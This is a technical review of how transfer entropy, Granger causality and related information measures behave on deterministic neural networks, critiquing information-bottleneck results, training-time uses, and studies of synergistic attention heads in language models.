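Granger's regressions contain a noise term, and Schreiber's formula compares probabilities, but a trained network computes every activation exactly from its input. Some networks use random steps such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, but *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that these networks are typically deterministic at test time. The only remaining randomness comes from the researcher's sampling of texts.

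Variation in the parts of the network that the researcher does not condition on can often serve as the noise. In the earlier example $Y = X + V$, the source $X$ and the rest of the residual stream $V$ are independent with variance 1. Without conditioning, $V$ acts as noise and $I(X;Y)$ is 0.347 nats. Conditioning on the sum $X+V$ reduces this to zero, because the sum already determines $Y$. Conditioning on $V$ alone makes it infinite, because $X$ then determines $Y$ exactly. The result for the same noiseless equation therefore depends on what the researcher conditions on.

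### Where the infinity comes from

An exact copy of a continuous variable preserves infinitely many digits, so the mutual information between the variable and its copy is infinite. Suppose a neuron copies a standard normal input. If we round the input to the nearest 0.1, it has an entropy of 5.4 bits, and we can recover all 5.4 bits from the neuron's activation. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 gives 8.7 bits, and each further digit adds another 3.3 bits.

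*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that a continuous input shares infinite information with a deterministic layer, even one that isn't a plain copy, for almost all weights if the neurons use common functions such as tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU. Estimators still return finite numbers, but the paper warns that these reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true value. For an exact copy, for example, a nearest-neighbour estimator returns its maximum possible value, which rises with the number of samples.

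With a finite list of inputs, the amount of information a layer has about the input is finite, but its value is usually uninformative. If 4,096 equally likely inputs each produce a different activation pattern, the layer has $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits of information about the input. Training can change every weight without changing this number, as long as each input still produces a different pattern.

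### A finding that depended on the bins

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that a layer's information about the input first rises and then falls during training. They proposed that the second phase, compression, explains why networks perform well on new data. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with a small network that sorts 4,096 equally likely inputs into two classes. Its neurons used tanh, which keeps outputs between $-1$ and 1, and they divided that range into 30 equal bins for the analysis.

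The replication showed the same compression. It disappeared when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They explained the difference with a single neuron that computes $h = \tanh(wX)$ from a Gaussian input. As the weight $w$ grows, the binned information rises at first, because the outputs spread over more bins. Later almost all outputs fall into the two outermost bins, near $-1$ and 1, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit, although the true mutual information between $h$ and $X$ is infinite throughout.

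Most layers of the tanh network also stopped showing compression when Saxe and colleagues changed only the bins, spacing them evenly in the neuron's net input rather than in its output. At full machine precision, the information stayed at 12 bits throughout in most layers and fell only in the smallest, highest layers, late in training.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the earlier studies had measured clustering. In a deterministic network, the binned information equals the entropy of the binned activations, which falls when inputs gather into tight clusters. The inputs did cluster, mostly with others of the same class, but the network could not have lost information about them. Binning also sometimes missed clustering. In a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, even two bins per neuron gave almost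 every one of 10,000 images its own pattern, so the measure stayed near $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$ nats in every layer throughout training.

These studies measured information between the input and a layer, but the same problem affects transfer entropy between components. If training pushes two neurons towards their extremes, a binned estimate of the transfer entropy between them can change even though finer bins would show no change.

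### What a Granger residual contains

A linear regression always returns a finite number for noisy data, and it usually returns a reasonable-looking one for a deterministic network too. But the residual has a different meaning in a deterministic network, where part of it comes from variables the researcher did not condition on and the rest comes from the linear model's misfit. If the conditioning set determines the target, the residual is entirely misfit.

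Suppose the conditioning variable $Z$ is standard normal, the target is $Y = Z^2$, and the source is $|Z|$. Once $Z$ is known, the source adds nothing. A regression that is linear in $Z$ cannot use this, because $Z$ and $Z^2$ are uncorrelated, so the restricted error variance is the full variance of $Z^2$, which is 2. The source has variance $1 - 2/\pi = 0.363$ and a covariance of $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.798$ with the target, and it is uncorrelated with $Z$. Adding it to the regression therefore removes a share of the remaining variance equal to

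$$\frac{0.798^2}{2 \times 0.363} = 0.88$$

With 400 prompts, this gives an F-statistic of about 2,800, compared with 12.3 for the two neurons in the earlier example. More prompts or a stricter correction will not remove the false link. If the researcher adds $Z^2$ to the conditioning set, both regressions fit perfectly and the F-statistic becomes zero divided by zero.

ReLU neurons give an even larger false link. Let the target be $\max(0, Z)$ and the source $\max(0, -Z)$, which are two neurons that read the same quantity with opposite signs. Because

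$$\max(0,Z) = Z + \max(0,-Z)$$

the source removes 100% of the error left by a regression on $Z$, although neither neuron need affect the other.

The same misfit can occur in noisy systems, but there it makes up a smaller share of the error. If the squared target also had independent noise with variance 100, $|Z|$ would remove only 1.7% of the error. A deterministic network has no such noise, so even a slight curvature in the relation between the target and the conditioning set can account for most of the residual.

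### Why a more flexible test is not enough

A test that could fit any function of $Z$ would avoid these false links, but the theorem mentioned in the previous section limits such a test. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test wrongly rejects the independence of $X$ and $Y$ given $Z$ at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$. The same holds for any other significance level and any sample size, even if the variables are bounded.

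The proof hides one variable in another. Suppose $Z$ is 0.4172 and $X$, rounded to two digits, is 0.93. Changing $Z$ to 0.41720000000093 moves it by less than a trillionth, but anyone can now read the rounded $X$ from its last digits. The rounded $X$ therefore adds no information once $Z$ is known. Shah and Peters do this for every observation and add a little noise, which keeps the distribution continuous without destroying the hidden digits. In the resulting distribution, $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, but the samples are almost identical to those from the original. A test that rejects conditional independence for the original will therefore also reject it for the altered version, even though $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent there.

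The theorem depends on $Z$ being continuous. If $Z$ takes only two values, a researcher can test for independence separately at each value. Testing unconditional independence doesn't face this obstacle either, because shuffling one variable always gives a valid test.

The theorem does not cover activations that are exact functions of one another, because their joint distribution has no density. But a deterministic network can produce something close to the hidden digits in the proof. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that such a network can encode information about its input in arbitrarily fine variations of a layer's activations. The residual stream may therefore determine a source's activation even though no regression a researcher is likely to try would recover it.

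Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a test requires knowledge of the data. Their own generalised covariance measure requires that the researcher can predict both source and target well enough from the conditioning set, and that the prediction errors have some real randomness. In the squared example, $Z$ determines both variables, so perfect regressions would leave no errors to correlate. Linear regressions leave errors of $Z^2 - 1$ and $|Z| - 0.80$, whose correlation of 0.94 comes entirely from the models' poor fit.

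### What each repair measures

The usual repairs make the result finite, but they do so by replacing the original quantity with another.

Adding independent noise to the recorded target makes $I(X;Y|V)$ finite. In the example $Y = X + V$, it falls from infinity to 2.31 nats when the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and to 4.61 nats when the standard deviation is 0.01. The result measures how clearly the source's contribution stands out against noise of a chosen size, so it depends on the scale of the activations. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Making the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged. But if the first weight was originally 1 and the input and the noise both have variance 1, the hidden neuron's information about the input rises from 0.5 to 3.3 bits.

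Noise added only during analysis can also make information appear to increase with depth. Suppose the first layer outputs $0.1X$ and the second multiplies this by ten. If noise of variance 1 is added separately to each recording, the first layer appears to carry 0.007 bits about $X$ and the second 0.5 bits. This increase could not happen in a real noisy channel, because noise in the first layer would reach the second.

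Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, so the measure describes the noisy network itself. On handwritten digits, a network with a noise level of 0.05 made an average of 50 errors, the same as the noiseless version. The average rose to 51 errors at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. At low noise levels, the two kinds of network also formed similar internal representations, so the noisy network is a reasonable substitute. But someone studying an existing language model would have to check that adding noise leaves its behaviour intact, and probably retrain it if not.

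Estimation still required many samples. For a network whose largest hidden layer had ten neurons, the worst-case theory called for four billion samples to keep the error to about 10% of the plotted range, though Goldfeld and colleagues found that the results were stable with four million or more.

Quantising the target into bins measures how many distinguishable levels the source can move it between, but the researcher decides which levels count as distinct. In the same example, target bins of width 0.1 give 3.7 nats when $V$ is known exactly, and each halving of the width adds another 0.69 nats. Binning $V$ as well risks the false links that coarse histories create. The computer's own rounding is too fine to help, since single precision allows roughly $2^{32}$ values per neuron.

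A researcher can condition on a coarse summary of the network, such as a few components or a compressed version of the stream. The test then measures the dependence that remains given that summary, and the rest of the network acts as noise. They can also replace the target's exact activation with a coarse message, in Venkatesh and colleagues' sense of the word. If the message is whether a subject is singular or plural, no component can provide more than 1 bit of information about it, however precise the component's activation.

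One repair is to interpret the result relative to a restricted class of predictors. The 88% in the squared example correctly measures how much $|Z|$ helps someone who can use only linear regression, though it is a false link if read as conditional dependence. For someone who can also square $Z$, $|Z|$ adds nothing. This repair requires the least change to a Granger test, since the test already restricts its predictors, but the study must then present its result as a statement about predictors of that class.

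### Injecting noise into a layer

Noise can also replace the activations instead of blurring them. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, set every neuron in a layer to an independent random value, drawn evenly from its range. They then measured the mutual information between that layer and the next, which they call effective information:

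$$EI = I(L_1; L_2) \mid do(L_1 = H^{\max})$$

The *do* means that the researcher sets the values of layer $L_1$ rather than observing them, and $H^{\max}$ stands for the distribution with the greatest entropy. Because the values are random, no common cause can link the two layers, and any information they share must come from the injected noise. Effective information is therefore an interventional measure, unlike transfer entropy, and it does not depend on a collection of texts or images.

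For a single connection between sigmoid neurons, effective information is highest at a weight of about 2.72. Larger weights push the second neuron towards its extremes, where it hardly responds to changes in its input. With several connections, effects can overlap. If two neurons feed a third with equal weights, the third neuron's output does not show which of them was active. Marrow and colleagues call this loss of information "degeneracy". They calculate it by randomising one neuron at a time, adding up the information each connection transmits alone, and subtracting the effective information of the whole layer.

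Marrow and colleagues tracked these quantities while training small networks on two standard tasks, classifying iris flowers and handwritten digits. Effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest, and it was mostly flat once the network had begun to overfit. They ran each condition three times and judged the match with the error curve by eye. The digit network had layers of only 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons, and they had to shrink the images to 5 by 5 pixels and drop half the digits to make the calculation feasible. Each measurement used ten million noise samples.

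Marrow and colleagues write that their results contradict the claim that information in a deterministic system is always infinite, because effective information converges for a finite number of bins. Any binned quantity does this, so the convergence does not show that the value is independent of the number of bins. For example, a connection that copies its input has an effective information of 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64. Sums over pairs of neurons depend less on the number of bins. In the preprint of *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, the total over all pairs in a layer with 30 inputs and 30 outputs converged to about the same value for different numbers of bins, provided there were enough bins. For each pair, the other 29 randomised inputs act as noise, as $V$ did for $X$.

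Independent, evenly spread values may also be very unlike the activations that the layer produces on real inputs. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) adapts the measure to decide which neurons to remove from a network. It uses Gaussian noise, which it describes as closer to real data, and injects this noise only at the network's input, from where it propagates. This produces combinations of activations that the network can reach, but hidden neurons again share common causes, so a dependence between two of them no longer shows that one affects the other.

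A compromise is to run the network on real prompts and add a little independent noise to one source. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of the source given the conditioning set is known, and here the researcher knows it because their own program generates the noise. Because the network has no noise of its own, the researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the added noise and attribute any difference in the target, apart from rounding, to that noise.

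## What have studies of trained networks done with these measures?

Only a few published studies apply transfer entropy, or a related measure, to the components of a network. *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks* (Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter, 2017) used transfer entropy to choose where to add feedback links to an image classifier. *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024; first appeared in 2021) built it into a training algorithm. Moldovan and colleagues also tracked it during training in their study of adjacent layers, described earlier. Two 2026 studies of language models, one by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues and the other titled *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a related decomposition of information.

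| Study | One time step | Signal | Estimator | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog and colleagues | next image | active or not | counts | target's last response, units in the layers between |
| Moldovan and colleagues, training algorithm | next training sample | active or not | counts | target's last response |
| Moldovan and colleagues, adjacent layers | next training sample | active or not | counts | target's last response |
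| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | next generated token | norm of output | lagged decomposition | nothing outside the pair |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* | next generated token | norm of output | lagged decomposition, Gaussian | nothing outside the pair |

None of the five studies compares its estimates with values from shuffled activations or corrects for the number of pairs.

### Feedback links in an image classifier

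Herzog and colleagues trained AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They computed transfer entropy from each unit to the later units it could affect. Only the 1,280 units in layers 2 to 5 could receive feedback. A lag of one step meant one image, so they were testing whether the source's response to one image helps predict the target's response to the next. For units in non-adjacent layers, they also conditioned on units in between. They computed each value separately for every class and averaged the ten results.

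Herzog and colleagues added a feedback link from the later unit to the earlier one wherever the average transfer entropy between them fell below a threshold. Links that spanned more layers got larger weights, but none exceeded the smallest weight in the trained network. The rule adds links where transfer entropy is low, even though the abstract presents it as a measure of a pathway's relevance. Herzog and colleagues argue that a low value between distant units indicates a long path that should be strengthened. At a threshold of 0.9, the rule added about 3,000 links to the existing 3,877, and accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.6% with no further training.

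Shuffling the feedback weights reduced accuracy to 18% on average, and giving all links the same weight raised it to 87% at best. The arrangement of the weights therefore matters, but these controls do not isolate the contribution of transfer entropy, because they also destroy the relation between a link's weight and its length. A better control would pick the pairs at random while keeping the number of links of each length the same.

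The transfer entropy values are also hard to explain. CIFAR-10 pictures normally come in no meaningful order, so a unit's response to one picture should provide almost no information about another unit's response to the next. For binary signals and the 6,000 pictures of one class, chance alone would give a transfer entropy of about 0.0002 nats. The reported mean is 0.8, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a binary target. The researchers may have rescaled the values, or the order of the pictures may have affected them.

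The accuracy figure is also not an independent test, because Herzog and colleagues computed transfer entropy on the complete dataset, grouped by label. The 10,000 test pictures and their labels therefore helped determine where the feedback links went. Moldovan and colleagues report that in a 2020 follow-up, Herzog's group kept only about 3.5% of all possible feedback links and tuned their strengths with a genetic algorithm.

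### Transfer entropy during training

Moldovan and colleagues used transfer entropy to modify training. They recorded the activations in the last two layers of several image classifiers, set each activation to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and computed transfer entropy for pairs of neurons over windows of 90 to 4,000 training samples. After each batch, the algorithm multiplied the updated weights by the identity matrix minus the matrix of transfer entropies.

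On four of five datasets, the modified networks reached a target accuracy in fewer epochs (passes through the training data), taking five instead of six on CIFAR-10. But the extra computation made each epoch slower, and total training time increased on four of the five datasets, rising from 492 to 10,550 seconds on CIFAR-10. Moldovan and colleagues report one figure per setting, without the spread across repeated runs, and some differences are small. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy after 23 epochs was 97.00% with transfer entropy and 97.02% without it.

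Transfer entropy has been described as a smoothing factor that makes training more stable. A constant factor of similar size might have the same effect, but the experiments compare training with transfer entropy only to ordinary training.

In their overview *Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks*, Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan (2025) give a simpler version for small networks, which multiplies each weight's update by one minus the transfer entropy. They caution that a high value does not prove causation. They also mention that on large datasets, longer series tend to give values of only $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, too small to be useful in training. Values this small would be expected if the true transfer entropy were zero. By the bias formula given earlier, two unrelated binary signals have an estimated transfer entropy of about $1/n$ nats, where $n$ is the number of observations, so 10,000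 samples would give $10^{-4}$ and a million would give $10^{-6}$. The larger values from short windows could also be mostly bias, since a window of 100 samples gives about 0.01 nats by chance. Comparing the estimates with those from shuffled series would show whether they exceed this bias.

The same bias could explain the main finding of Moldovan and colleagues' study of adjacent layers. They trained small networks on datasets such as Iris (measurements of flowers) and larger networks on images. Transfer entropy fell within each epoch and from one epoch to the next, roughly in step with the training error. They associated an early, fast fall with fitting the data, and the later, steadier values with compression, the second phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed.

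For the smallest networks, they computed transfer entropy after each training sample, apparently on a series that grew during the epoch. If so, bias alone would lower the estimate from 0.02 nats after 50 samples to 0.003 after 300. Bias would not fully explain the fall between epochs, which could come from changes in how often the neurons are active. For Iris, they used windows of only 20 samples, which give about 0.05 nats by chance. Consecutive shuffled samples are poorly suited to detecting influence between layers, for the reasons given in the section on time, so there is little reason to expect a true value well above zero.

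### A lagged decomposition for pairs of heads

The language-model studies use integrated information decomposition, written ΦID, which Pedro Mediano and colleagues developed. It extends the partial information decomposition, described in the section on conditioning, to changes over time. In ΦID, the sources are two components at one step and the targets are the same two components at the next. The total to be divided is

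$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

At each of the two time steps, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ parts. One of these parts is the information that only the first component holds now and only the second holds one step later.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of the sixteen parts, information that is synergistic at both steps and information that is redundant at both steps. Suppose two components each output 0 or 1 at random, but whether they match stays the same from one step to the next. Neither component alone provides any information about the future, but the pair provides 1 bit, all of it synergistic at both steps. Now suppose the two components always output the same bit as each other, and that bit stays fixed over time but differs between prompts. The pair again provides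 1 bit, all of it redundant at both steps.

Transfer entropy is zero in both directions in each example. Writing $U_1$ and $U_2$ for unique information, $R$ for redundant and $S$ for synergistic, transfer entropy from the first component to the second is the sum of four parts:

$$T_{1\to 2} = (U_1 \to R) + (U_1 \to U_2) + (S \to R) + (S \to U_2)$$

Neither of the parts used in the study is among them. Both parts also stay the same when the two heads are swapped, so the graph the researchers build from them is undirected. The study thus measures how pairs of heads jointly persist over time and does not test whether one head influences the other.

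Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing dialogues. They recorded the norm of every head's output at each of the 100 tokens of a response. For the DeepSeek model, they recorded experts (alternative MLPs that the model switches between) instead of heads. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairings with other heads, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant.

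The norm discards the direction of a head's output, as the researchers acknowledge. They also did not condition on the tokens the model generated, which are a common cause of every head's output at the next step.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, discuss two further limits of the method. The study considers only pairs of heads, so it cannot detect synergy among three or more. It also needs a definition of redundancy, because mutual information alone does not determine how to divide the total. The study defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' contributions. Riedl and Rosas call this definition standard for Gaussian variables, but in general it gives only an upper bound on redundancy. Overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy, since the two have to balance.

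#### What training and ablation add

The middle region might have been a product of the architecture, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the analysis on checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B, which are copies saved during training. The pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, which is good evidence that the architecture alone does not produce it. But a barely trained model also generates near-random text, so the text may have changed along with the weights. Feeding every checkpoint the same fixed text would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text.

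The researchers then found that ablating heads in order of their synergy ranking changed the model's output probabilities more than ablating them in random order. In a second experiment, they added noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads. This lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads did.

They also fine-tuned half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and repeated each condition five times. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5). With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, the differences were not significant. For each run, they reported the best of six checkpoints, chosen by accuracy on MATH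 itself, so the scores are probably somewhat too high in all conditions.

These interventions show that the ranking identifies important heads, but not that synergy makes them important. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones mostly in the outer layers, so the comparison is partly between depths. Ranking heads by their distance from the middle layer might have worked nearly as well. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would test whether synergy matters apart from depth. Riedl and Rosas, the second of whom also worked on the original study, go beyond the evidence when they call the synergistic region causally necessary for abilities that require integration.

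#### The reasoning study

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process* applies nearly the same method to ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It reports a similar middle region in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, though in the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the region lies closer to the early layers. When the researchers scored whole layers by their MLPs alone, the change across depth was more gradual. These results broadly replicate the earlier pattern on another task, but any error that comes from the method would affect both sets of results.

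The study excludes only pairs with fewer than five time steps. Five steps give four transitions between steps, and the Gaussian estimate needs the covariance matrix of four variables (two heads, each at two steps). When this matrix is estimated from only four observations, its determinant is always zero, which makes the estimated information infinite. Such cases may be rare, since answers to these questions are usually much longer. But even with 20 transitions, the estimate for two unrelated heads is about 0.1 nats by chance.

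To test the scores, the researchers removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly in random order, and most slowly when they removed the most redundant heads first. They excluded the first and last layers, which reduces the problem of depth but does not remove it.

They also intervened on whole layers of Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, they took the input of a later layer, subtracted what an earlier layer had added to the residual stream, and recomputed only the later layer. Subtracting the contributions of middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. This experiment tests the direct influence of the earlier layer on the later one, but it is evidence about the layers and does not depend on the information decomposition.

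### A proposal for attention heads

Neither language-model study tests whether one head's activation helps predict another's beyond what a conditioning set already predicts. Mechanistic Validity, the unreviewed online catalogue mentioned earlier, proposes such a test most explicitly. It recommends using the kind of filter described in the first section and following up with activation patching. This division of work is sensible, but the details are less sound.

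The Granger formula uses the same-numbered head one layer below the target as the target's history. This choice is arbitrary and rules out some links in advance. If the target is head 5 of layer 9 and the source is head 5 of layer 8, the test adds a variable that is already in the regression, so the gain is always zero. This excludes 132 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small.

Mechanistic Validity also interprets Granger causality in both directions as a sign of a shared upstream cause, but a direct link can produce the same result. If a source head has variance 1, a target head copies it with independent noise of variance 1, and neither head is related to the history terms, then each head explains half of the other's variance. With 40 prompts, the F-statistic would be around 37 in both directions, and a user of the catalogue would dismiss a real link as confounded. The catalogue's interpretation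 of transfer entropy has the same fault.

#### Stability selection on 40 prompts

The proposed procedure is called oCSE, which usually stands for optimal causation entropy. Mechanistic Validity instead expands it as both "observational Causal Structure Evaluation" and "Observational Circuit Structure Evaluation" on the same page. The procedure estimates transfer entropy on many bootstrap samples and keeps the links that appear in more than a chosen share of them, whereas optimal causation entropy adds and removes candidate sources step by step.

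According to the catalogue, this controls the false discovery rate. That claim is based on a misreading of the stability selection theorem that also appears in CausationEntropy's documentation. The theorem's actual bound also requires a limit on how many links the procedure selects each time, and the catalogue does not set one.

The example command runs the analysis on 40 prompts for two tasks. One is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence with the name that has not been repeated. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* describes a circuit of 26 heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. Suppose a late head in the circuit has 20 candidate sources below it, each reduced to one number. A regression on all of them has 21 coefficients. A bootstrap sample of 40 contains only about 25 different prompts, which leaves about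 four degrees of freedom, and a random half of the prompts would leave none. Conditioning on all earlier heads in the model (up to 132) is impossible with 40 prompts unless the method adds a penalty or selects variables.

Testing one pair at a time with a single history term is feasible but has little statistical power. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests, the source would have to reduce the error variance by about 17%.

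#### One script with several descriptions

The catalogue assigns the same script, `07_ocse.py`, to four different methods. On one page, the script estimates conditional mutual information given the target's other possible sources. On another, it measures how well natural variation in one component predicts variation in later ones. The page on transfer entropy describes it as tracking how perturbations of one component spread to others, which would make it an intervention. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation*, whose title is a third expansion of the abbreviation, gives the formula

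$$\mathrm{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_s}\right|^2 \mathrm{Var}(a_s)\right]$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $y$ the target. If gradients are unavailable, it substitutes the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains ($R^2$). Neither version has a conditioning set.

These calculations can give different answers about whether a link exists. The table shows the results of three of them for simple linear systems in which the first variable and all noise terms have variance 1. The conditional mutual information holds $Z$ or $W$ fixed in systems that include one.

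| System | Conditional mutual information | $R^2$ | Squared gradient times variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ affects $Y$ directly | 0.35 nats | 0.50 | 1 |
| $X$ affects $Y$ only through $Z$ | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| $W$ affects both $X$ and $Y$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Conditional mutual information detects only the direct link, while the gradient detects influence by any route. $R^2$ is positive in all three systems, including the one in which $X$ has no influence on $Y$. The gradient needs no conditioning set because it is computed from the network's equations rather than from correlations across prompts. Mechanistic Validity warns that common causes can confound the score, but this is true only of the regression version.

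A web search found neither the script's code nor any results computed with it, so it is unclear which of these calculations the script performs.

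## Does a positive test mean that one component influences another?

Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity, which is statistical dependence between signals, from effective connectivity, which is the circuitry that produces that dependence (*On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*). Granger causality and transfer entropy measure functional connectivity. Researchers have tested how much these measures also reveal about circuitry by applying them to systems whose wiring was already known.

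### Systems with known wiring

The MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple I and other early computers, has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They averaged the activity of the transistors in each of five regions, much as a brain recording averages nearby neurons, and ran a conditional Granger analysis on the five signals.

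Some of the resulting links were correct, such as the one from the registers, which hold numbers the processor is working on, to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong the analysis linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The wiring is the same in all three games, so a link that appears in only one of them reflects the activity during that game. The analysis might have missed the link in Pitfall because the accumulator passed little to the registers during start-up.

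Interventions on the chip were also easy to misread. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and some removals stopped only one game. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is still part of a general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment shows that the game depends on the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

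Tehrani-Saleh and Adami counted the errors transfer entropy produces when used to detect influence between neurons in small simulated brains. Each brain had 16 neurons that output 0 or 1, connected by logic gates with two inputs and one output. They used simulated evolution to produce brains for two tasks, detecting the direction of a moving object and locating a sound from the delay between its arrival at two ears. For the 98 brains that solved the first task perfectly and the 71 that solved the second, they worked out from the gates which neurons affect which. They then computed transfer entropy for every pair of neurons and counted any value above zero as a link.

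| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 13.1 (69.8% of real links) | 21.5 (80.9%) |
| False links | 15.2 (6.4% of unlinked pairs) | 34.4 (15.0%) |

False links outnumbered real ones in both tasks, even though the conditions were close to ideal. The neurons had no noise, the researchers recorded all of them, and the recordings covered every possible input. The false-alarm rates look low only because most pairs have no link. An average motion-detection brain had only about 19 real links among the 256 ordered pairs of its 16 neurons (counting each neuron paired with itself). Some false links ran in a direction that the wiring rules out, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute to periodic signals. The tests did not condition on any third neuron, so common causes probably produced other false links.

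The same figures are more favorable if transfer entropy is used only to choose which pairs to intervene on. In the motion task, a researcher who intervened on just the 28 pairs that tested positive would confirm 13 of the 19 real links and miss the other six, using about a ninth of the interventions needed to test every pair.

The size of the measure can also mislead. In *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011) analysed recordings from a small crab circuit that oscillates strongly and whose connections anatomists had mapped. They found Granger causality between neurons that have no connection. In computer models of the circuit, they found no direct relation between the strength of a synapse and its Granger causality, and concluded that the measure combines the synapse's contribution with the properties of the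 receiving neuron.

### What is the influence about?

Even when a test correctly detects a link, it doesn't show what information the source sends to the target. As noted in the first section, Venkatesh and colleagues found that the Granger influence can be larger in the direction opposite to the message.

A loop with feedback shows how. Suppose component $A$ holds a number $\theta$ with variance 1 and sends it to component $B$ over a noisy connection, so that $B$ receives $B_1 = \theta + n_1$, where the noise also has variance 1. The best estimate of $\theta$ from this is $B_1/2$. $B$ returns the estimate over a much cleaner connection, with an error $f$ of variance 0.01. $A$ then sends the correction that $B$ still needs:

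$$A_2 = \theta - \tfrac12 B_1 - f \qquad\qquad B_2 = A_2 + n_2$$

where $n_2$ again has variance 1. Someone who knows only $A$'s past can predict $A_2$ with an error variance of 0.26, and $B$'s past reduces this to 0.01. Granger causality from $B$ to $A$ is therefore $\ln 26 = 3.26$. In the other direction, the error variance for $B_2$ falls from 1.51 to 1, which gives only 0.41. Yet the message $\theta$ travels from $A$ to $B$. The feedback has the larger Granger causality because the connection that carries it has less noise. A transformer reading a fixed text contains no such loop, but recurrent networks do.

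Venkatesh and colleagues' alternative first specifies the message $M$. Their definition requires that information about $M$ not vanish from the whole network at one step and reappear later. Measuring $I(M;X)$ separately for each neuron $X$ doesn't meet this requirement. For example, if one neuron outputs a random bit $K$ and another in the same layer outputs the exclusive-or of $M$ and $K$, neither output alone carries information about $M$, but a later neuron that reads both can recover it.

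They therefore also condition on other neurons in the same layer. In the version for artificial networks, the flow through a neuron $V$ is the largest value that any conditioning set can give:

$$F_M(V) = \max_{S}\; I(M; X_V \mid X_S)$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of neurons in the layer. In the example, both neurons have a flow of 1 bit. This means that the neuron with the random bit counts as carrying the message even though its output is independent of $M$. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this because an unbroken path from input to output requires it.

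Searching over all sets also takes a lot of computation. A layer with three neurons has only four sets to try for each neuron, but a layer with 32 attention heads has about two billion for each head. The largest of many noisy estimates will also usually be too high.

### Does message flow predict the effect of pruning?

Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) tested whether these flows identify the connections that matter. They first gave two counterexamples to explain why the answer was not obvious. In one, a neuron carries a lot of information about the message but has outgoing weights of zero, so removing it does not change the network's output.

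The second counterexample is a gate. Suppose $M$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an independent neuron $W$ outputs 0 or $-2$ with equal probability. A later neuron outputs $\max(0, M+W)$, which is $M$ when $W$ is 0 and zero when $W$ is $-2$. No information about $M$ flows through $W$, yet removing $W$ raises the output's information about $M$ from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

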